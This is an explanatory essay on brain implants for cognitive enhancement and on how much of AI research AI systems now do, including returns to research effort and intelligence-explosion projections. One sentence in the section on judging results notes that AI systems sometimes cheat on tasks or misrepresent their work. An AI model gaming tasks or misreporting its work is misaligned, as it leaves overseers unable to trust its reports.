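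Some workers would be worse off even if implants brought large shared benefits. If implants made a scarce skill common, people who already had it would lose the extra pay it brings. Buchanan, Sandberg and Savulescu have all said that enhancement would not worsen injustice if it were cheap and open to everyone. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* examines that claim by comparing enhancement with information technology. Most households in rich countries came to afford computers, but computers helped engineers far more than typists.

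### Early adopters and people who decline

The first users would probably be patients. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that the licensing system doesn't approve drugs for enhancement, so every existing drug that might sharpen healthy people's thinking began as a treatment for some disorder. If regulators treated implants the same way, healthy people would need a diagnosis to get one, and those who knew how to find a sympathetic doctor would have an advantage.

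Bostrom and Sandberg suggest allowing any enhancement that is no riskier than activities such as mountain climbing. They also suggest a licence for people who show that they understand the risks, though people with low ability, who may have the most to gain, could fail the test. In *Cognitive enhancement*, Vincent and Jane object that treating enhancement as a medical topic leads people to overlook the hazards to society. A medical regulator would check whether an implant harms its user, but probably not how it affects colleagues who refuse one.

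Buchanan expects useful enhancements to spread. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he compares them with literacy and other innovations that only a minority had at first, and argues that governments would have an interest in widening access because a more productive population makes a country richer. Bostrom and Sandberg think the benefits might even be large enough that subsidising enhancement for the poor would benefit everyone. They add that the gap in ability could shrink even if the income gap did not, since low performers improved the most in some drug studies.

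However, early buyers would keep some of their advantage after prices fell. If implants took ten years to become cheap, the first buyers would spend those years competing for university places and jobs against equally talented people who couldn't afford them, and many would still hold the positions they had won.

Once implants were common, refusing one would put people at a disadvantage. Bostrom and Sandberg mention the suggestion that many passengers and patients would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take drugs to stay alert. If employers responded to such preferences, people who didn't want to enhance themselves might no longer qualify for some jobs. Anomaly and Jones expect that opting out of genetic enhancement will become a greater disadvantage as more parents enhance their children, and they concede that such enhancement might eventually become positional.

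Bostrom and Sandberg compare this pressure with literacy. Governments make children learn to read, adults who can't read miss many opportunities, and learning to read changes how the brain processes language, yet hardly anyone objects. The comparison shows that social pressure alone doesn't make an enhancement wrong. Unlike literacy, though, an implant requires surgery, and a company could switch it off.

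Children cannot give informed consent to an implant. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that children can't consent to education either, and that its effects can also last a lifetime. The main international agreement on neurotechnology, drawn up by the UN agency UNESCO, nevertheless advises against non-therapeutic use by children, according to Smedley (2025). Waiting until adulthood would let people choose for themselves, but parents would feel strong pressure not to wait if implants helped most during schooling.

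### Objections that cheap access would not answer

The political philosopher Michael Sandel would object to implants even if everyone could afford one. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), he argues that people who regard their talents as gifts are humbler about success and more willing to share its rewards. If people chose their talents, the successful might feel that they owed nothing to others, and everyone would carry more responsibility for how their lives turned out. Sandel accepts that enhancement resembles the tutoring and expensive schools that already let families buy ability, and he criticises intensive parenting as well.

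Gordon (2024) concludes in *Cognitive enhancement, hyperagency, and responsibility explosion* that the worry about responsibility, though it looks persuasive at first, is not a good reason to resist cognitive enhancement.

Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed the reversal test for objections to enhancement. Under this test, anyone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences must either accept that lowering it would have good ones or explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Sandberg add that they know of no public policy meant to reduce people's mental capacity, whereas limits on lead in paint and water protect it. The test is useful against predictions of harm, but less so against Sandel, who objects to the desire for mastery rather than to any particular level of intelligence.

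Francis Fukuyama, another political theorist, was more worried about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, so people who altered theirs might claim to be superior. This isn't a strong objection to a five-point gain, because people already differ by far more than that and still have equal rights. It would be more serious if a minority acquired abilities far beyond those of anyone alive today.

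### Who controls the device

In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, Sparrow warns of an "enhanced rat race", in which people need ever newer enhancements to keep up. He says the risk depends on how fast the technology improves, whether people can update what they have, and how much the benefits depend on being ahead of other people. Implants would be easier to update than genes, since a company could send new software wirelessly. But new electrodes would require another operation, and a customer who disliked a higher subscription fee could not easily change supplier.

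An implant's maker could also go out of business or drop the product. Second Sight, an American company, sold retinal implants that gave blind people limited vision. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting them, which left more than 350 users without reliable repairs or upgrades. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes, although she had come to regard it as part of herself. People who had built careers on an implant could face a similar loss.

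Any device that accepts commands by radio is also a target for attackers. Pycroft and colleagues (2016) described how someone might hijack existing deep brain stimulators to drain their batteries, cause pain or alter patients' moods, and called this "brainjacking".

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to the data that devices collect. More than 190 countries adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026). Smedley explains that the recommendation asks governments to keep neurotechnology affordable, warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity, and calls for stricter rules on products that influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It also separates therapeutic uses from enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.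 UNESCO recommendations are not legally binding.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-sensing headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. Pluribus News counts five state laws on neural data, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont, but they leave gaps. Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify people, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, so it might not stop a company from using the data to guess a customer's mood. Cathy Kipp, the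 state senator who sponsored Colorado's law, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that she worried about how much more companies might be able to read from stored data five years later.

From January 2027, a new California law will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data, with an exception for safety. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $500 per violation. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that track how alert truck drivers and miners are. The exception might cover these headbands, and an employer might argue that it also covers a surgeon's implant.

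Few of these rules deal with signals that a device sends into the brain. Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026) is an exception, because it recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and a right to change one's mind about using a neurotechnology. Owners of a cognitive implant would need more than these rights. The right to stop using a device, for example, doesn't help someone who wants to keep it after its maker has closed.

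### Abler people and greater dangers

Widespread cognitive enhancement would also make people who want to do harm more capable. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it is easier to cause great harm than great good, and that scientific progress gives more and more people the means to cause great harm. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress, and only a few malicious people would need to misuse the results. They conclude that enhancement would do more harm than good unless people's moral character also improved, perhaps through biomedical methods.

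An invented example shows how a small gain could matter. Suppose that making a catastrophic weapon takes an IQ above 145, and that one in 100,000 of the people who reach that level would want to make one. In a world of 8 billion people, that is about 110 people now, and it would be about 300 if everyone gained five points. A real attacker would also need training, materials and probably accomplices, so there would be far fewer real threats, but their number could still grow in the same proportion.

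Critics reply that greater ability also helps people prevent disasters. The philosopher John Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that moral behaviour depends largely on reasoning, so better reasoning can make people behave better. He also argued that science supplies defences as well as weapons. Elizabeth Fenton (2010) pointed out that biomedical moral enhancement would itself require much scientific progress, so holding back cognitive enhancement could delay the remedy that Persson and Savulescu want. Some writers would like to enhance people before anyone builds much stronger AI, so that abler people can deal with its risks.

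Anomaly and Jones argue that cognitive enhancement is partly a form of moral enhancement, because wealthier and more trusting societies make generosity less risky. But they also say that smarter people aren't generally nicer. In the laboratory games, high-scoring pairs cooperated because they would benefit in later rounds. Someone planning a mass killing has no such reason to cooperate, so those experiments don't answer Persson and Savulescu's argument. They are more relevant to slow problems such as pollution, where millions of people need to cooperate for years.

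Competition could make it harder for countries to be cautious about implants. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that once some nations adopted genetic enhancement, others would fear falling behind economically, scientifically and militarily, and the same reasoning applies to implants. Armed forces are already interested. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped pay for the memory experiments by Hampson's and Ezzyat's groups because it wanted to treat soldiers with brain injuries. In 2021 the British and German defence ministries published a joint study of human augmentation, which suggested that national interest, rather than ethical argument, might decide whether countries use it.

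### Would people want one?

In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about a brain implant that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. 13% thought that widespread use would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. 20% said they would want one themselves, and 78% said they would not. But 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move. In a 2016 Pew survey with different wording, 32% said they would want an implant to improve their concentration and thinking.

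These answers are a weak guide to what people would do. Respondents were imagining a device that didn't exist, so none of their friends or rivals had one. Attitudes could change once implants are in use, as attitudes to reproductive technology did after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978. Bostrom and Sandberg note that the psychological harms predicted by critics of IVF did not appear.

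Even if the answers were accurate and only a fifth of American adults got implants, that would be about 50 million people, enough for employers to notice a difference. Some of the other four fifths might then find it harder to refuse.

### How much would change

A five-point gain would probably make the world richer but leave people's lives and institutions recognisable. Bostrom and Sandberg report that average intelligence test scores in most Western countries rose by about 2.5 points per decade during the twentieth century, so five points is about two decades of that rise. They think the rise mostly reflected particular skills rather than general reasoning, so a five-point gain from an implant might have a larger effect. On the assumptions in the table, researchers would do a year's work in nine and a half months.

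If implants raised everyone's IQ by 30 points, a quarter of the population would score above today's average for physicists with doctorates. Researchers would do a decade's work in two and a half years, if laboratories and experiments could keep up. Schools, examinations and professions would have to change, because they are all designed for a world where such ability is rare. But most of these people would be like people who already exist, so the change might resemble the spread of literacy more than the arrival of a new kind of mind.

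Writers who predict a change in kind are usually thinking of stronger minds. As Yudkowsky describes this position in the MIRI post, nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent, just as nobody can know where Deep Blue will move without playing chess as well as it does. The argument applies only to minds beyond the best human ones, and even for those it overstates the unpredictability, since a spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat an ordinary player.

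An implant that raised IQ by 30 points might make some people far more able than today's best scientists. If IQ follows a bell curve even at the extremes, about 250,000 people now have an IQ above 160, and only about eight have one above 190. If the implant helped the most able people as much as everyone else, all 250,000 would pass 190. If it mainly helped low performers, as some drugs seem to, there could be many more people as able as today's best scientists but nobody far beyond them.

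## How much of AI research AI now does

The AI loop has started, but the human loop hasn't. No implant has yet raised a healthy person's reasoning ability, while the companies that develop the most capable AI systems already use them to build the next ones. In 2026 two of these companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), published figures on how much of this work AI does. Most of the figures concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running code and reading the results.

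### From choosing a question to training the next model

An AI research project usually starts with a question, such as whether a new way of filtering the training data would help. Researchers design an experiment, write the code, run it on a small model and judge the results. If the idea works, they use it to train the next full-sized model. AI is strongest in the middle of this sequence.

People still choose most of the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's research agents by type. Agents did more of every type in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Specialists have rated some AI-generated ideas highly before seeing them tested. Si and colleagues (2025) asked 43 researchers to spend more than 100 hours each carrying out an idea from either a person or an AI system. Once the results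 were in, ratings fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Newer systems may be better at choosing ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite research in which AI was sometimes more accurate than experts at predicting which ideas would work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never became good at choosing questions. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. But the article also reports that employees who work with AI now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. So choosing well among them may matter more than it used to.

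AI can design experiments once someone has chosen the question and the measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, or perhaps 80 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power. However, few research questions have such a clear score, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

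AI has taken over coding more fully than any other step of AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company counted the lines that reached production and could be traced to Claude. The rest includes files generated by other software, so people wrote less than 20%. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. People still review the code, but Claude writes it so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude also reviews code, and the company estimates that an automated check of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

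Agents are also good at getting experiments to run and at speeding them up. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training.

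Agents have also helped with real training. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams report falling attendance at their office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

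Judging results and deciding what to do next are harder to delegate. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64%. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude might give a useful second opinion, but a researcher who always followed its advice would lose many good decisions. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so someone has to check what they report.

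AI agents help train, evaluate and secure OpenAI's future models, but people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that an AI system can yet design and train its own successor without people.

### The laboratories' own measurements

Anthropic has tried to express AI's role in a single number, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

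Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, so close collaboration was still much more common than AI leadership. None reached AL5, the level at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal July 2026 documents and messages and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels. Anthropic was therefore measuring its own work with its own product, and if Claude tends to overestimate its contribution, the whole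 index could be affected.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when people stop directing the AI closely and start supervising it, so a modest improvement in reliability could reclassify many similar tasks at once. The index doesn't measure speed either. A task that Claude leads might take a tenth of the usual time or as long as before.

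In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI agents still need a good deal of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at real tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI counts a brief correction the same as an afternoon of constant guidance, so the figure doesn't measure how much human time these tasks took.

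By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to the company. Before June, they had worked less than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI services a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Mint.

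eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the total as eight hours spent solving a problem. The figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its research staff.

### What outside tests have found

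A company can't tell how much AI helps by comparing work done with and without it, because people may use AI for the tasks it suits best. A randomised trial avoids this problem. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

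Those AI tools are badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. But the developers' mistaken impression is still relevant, because many newer figures rely on people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR started a second trial later in 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first one now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished about 4% faster, but both results were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some declined to join or didn't submit tasks they wanted to use it for. The trial was probably missing the tasks where AI would have helped most, so METR considered its results unreliable and likely to understate the benefit. As agents improve, it will get even harder to find people willing to work without them.

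Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's impressions, which can be mistaken. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

Other researchers have tested whether agents can do a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects by other scientists. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, but they fit the companies' own accounts, in which AI carries out experiments well but has weaker judgement.

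An earlier automated system had more success with reviewers. Chan and colleagues report that it generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference. The researchers in Kirgis's study had also worked on the same questions, so they were better placed than most reviewers to spot a weak result.

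AI performance on standardised tests is similarly uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. A program can measure every attempt at an optimisation problem, while a debugging problem may give the solver few clues about progress.

High benchmark scores don't always mean useful work. Whitfill and colleagues (2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench, a widely used test of bug fixing. A change can pass the tests and still be too badly written for others to build on.

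### More code, faster engineers and faster progress

The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean each engineer was 8 times as productive or that AI improved 8 times as fast.

Much of the additional code is work nobody would otherwise have done. If an engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024 and 8 units in 2026, with 80% from Claude, Claude contributed 6.4 units. At most one of those replaced code the engineer used to write, so more than four fifths of Claude's code was extra. Some of that extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive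 even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code.

Engineers also do much more than write code. Suppose coding took half an engineer's time and AI made it 8 times as fast. If meetings, planning and reviewing took as long as before, the engineer would finish a project only 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's employees estimate a larger gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

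METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

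Even a true fourfold gain in staff output wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and some take a long time to run. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

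The two claims can both be true, depending on how much staff productivity contributes to progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a fortyfold speed-up of research labour, which it argues would much more than double progress. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. The table applies both estimates to three reported productivity gains, assuming that the elasticity of progress with respect to staff productivity is constant.

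| Reported gain in staff productivity | Speed of progress if a 40-fold gain doubles it (Anthropic) | Speed of progress if a 5-fold gain doubles it (Redwood Research) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 1.07 times | 1.16 times |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 1.14 times | 1.35 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

None of these combinations doubles the speed of progress, but the differences between them are large. At 1.07 times the usual speed, a year of research would take about eleven months, and at 1.8 times it would take less than seven. Redwood Research also doubts that the fourfold gain was real, and says that a real one would lead it to expect AI to reach major milestones much sooner.

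Another approach is to look for a speed-up in AI progress itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam sees no improvement in the results of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If AI were close to taking over research, we would expect steady gains on such tasks. But these tasks cover only part of the job, and agents could save researchers a lot of time without solving the hardest problems.

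Broader measures don't show a recent speed-up either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score started growing about 90% faster in April 2024. Coding agents can't explain that change, because Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, only in February 2025. Epoch notes that the change coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. According to a later Epoch analysis, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, close to Epoch's earlier estimate of 15. The index didn't accelerate again during 2026, even though AI's share of research work grew enormously that year.

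This supports Naam's doubt that an explosion has already begun. AI may still be contributing, because progress might have slowed without it as ideas got harder to find. Research also takes time to improve released models. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so we can learn little from models released that summer about the effect of the 26% it led in August.

A sudden improvement would be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview was a large step up from earlier Claude models, but *Over eight months of progress in two* attributes much of the jump to larger or better pretraining, the initial stage of training on huge amounts of data. If so, progress could slow again with later models.

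Outsiders can't separate AI's contribution from that of additional staff and computing power without figures that the companies haven't published. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, and for a breakdown of research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much more productive people become when they use a more capable model. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents internally grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. That share must therefore have started at no more than 1%, but the company didn't say how high it had risen.

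## Whether automated AI research would outrun diminishing returns

People still direct most AI research. If AI systems did all of it with a fixed supply of computing power, progress would speed up only if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, using data from years when people did the research. For example, if efficiency doubled every eight months and effort doubled every twelve, r would be 1.5.

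### Measuring efficiency and effort

Researchers measure efficiency by comparing the computing power needed to reach the same result in different years. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a given standard in 2019 took 1/44 of the computing power it had taken in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled about every 8 months for language models between 2012 and 2023, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, and that uncertainty alone could change r almost threefold.

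Recent models are harder to measure because little reliable information exists about the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models in the first stage of training, to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1.

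Research effort is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers. But ideas often cross between fields, so a count of papers about language leaves out work such as the computer vision research that inspired a technique used in the Transformer. A count of one company's staff has the same problem, since companies use ideas from universities. If effort has grown more slowly outside the companies than inside them, estimates based on company staff overstate the growth in total effort and therefore underestimate r.

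### What the estimates of r show

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
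| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson calculated the last one by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees, and they warn readers not to rely on it. They consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant to leading AI systems, but its plausible range is still wide, from 0.8 to 2.4.

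These estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, such as giving models better tools. They also leave out new abilities, counting only gains in the efficiency of existing ones. Eth and Davidson adjusted for both and guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments. These adjustments are rough judgements, and they change r by more than the gap between image recognition and most of the other fields in the table.

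The pace of progress would vary widely across the final range. Ignoring duplicated effort, suppose that efficiency doubles in the first month after AI can do all AI research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and a 32-fold gain takes about ten months. If r is 2, the same gain takes less than three months, and the doublings keep getting shorter. Even with r at 0.7, then, there would be a year of very fast progress, although it would be slowing.

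Ho and Whitfill estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, in one case to 0.4.

This appears to support Eth and Davidson, but the two sets of estimates share a statistical method and count researchers in similar ways, so any flaw in the method or the counting would affect both. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume steady progress.

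They therefore tried a different measure of effort, using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing power made up about two thirds of the research budget. Weighting the two rates by their budget shares implies that research effort rose about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year, so r comes out at just under 1.

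In that calculation, research effort includes computing power for experiments. If only labour grew, research effort would rise much more slowly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this could cut the effective value of r by two-thirds, which would put all their estimates below 1. The size of the cut depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

Chan and colleagues give other reasons why the true value might differ from the estimates. Most estimates measure the efficiency of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of using one. Nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. Past gains may also have depended on growing computing power, since the Transformer helps large models much more than small ones. On the other hand, counting researchers could understate the value of making each one more capable.

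### The tenfold projection

Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central values after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation uses Jones's equation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and so an r of about 1.4. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from an estimate of how fast software is improving now. The total is

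4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The λ of 1.40 is the weakest number here. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would require researchers to help one another enough to outweigh any duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic and blame it partly on poor data. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. But the ratio determines only whether progress speeds up, and the speed depends on the difference between λ and β.

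Suppose λ is 0.6, as in earlier examples, and r is still about 1.4. Then β is about 0.43, and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of one and a half. It also takes about 20 doublings instead of nine, so efficiency has to rise about a millionfold instead of about 500-fold. r therefore has to stay above 1 over a much wider range of efficiency.

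The starting pace matters too. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain in efficiency each year, or a doubling about every 7.6 months. With that starting pace, Chan and colleagues' exponents would give a tenfold speed-up in about two years and five months.

The projection also covers only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that recent AI progress has come about equally from better software and more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, software progress ten times as fast as today's would make overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

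The projection could also be too slow, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the new workforce from OpenAI's chips, which can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that allows up to eight hours, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do research at the leading companies.

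That estimate assumes expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a person's thought. In that case, 10 million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson still expect costs to fall soon afterwards, and their rough guess is that the larger workforce would shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two months.

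### Is today's loop strong enough?

All these estimates of r concern a loop in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to accelerate by itself. In their calculation, the strength of the loop, which has to exceed 1, is the product of three terms:

- the returns to research effort, r
- the percentage increase in research effort from a more capable AI system
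- the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and set r at 1. The third term is about 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles, or each further doubling will take longer than the last. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is about 15% per point (1 / 6.5, with continuous compounding). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

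Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which puts the loop's strength at about 0.56, well below the threshold.

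Each number could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They leave out the computing power used to run AI research agents, because nobody outside the companies knows its share of spending. The table shows results for other values of r.

| r | Increase in research effort needed per point | Total increase needed over 16 points | Strength of the loop with a 9% increase per point |
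|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% | 34-fold | 0.39 |
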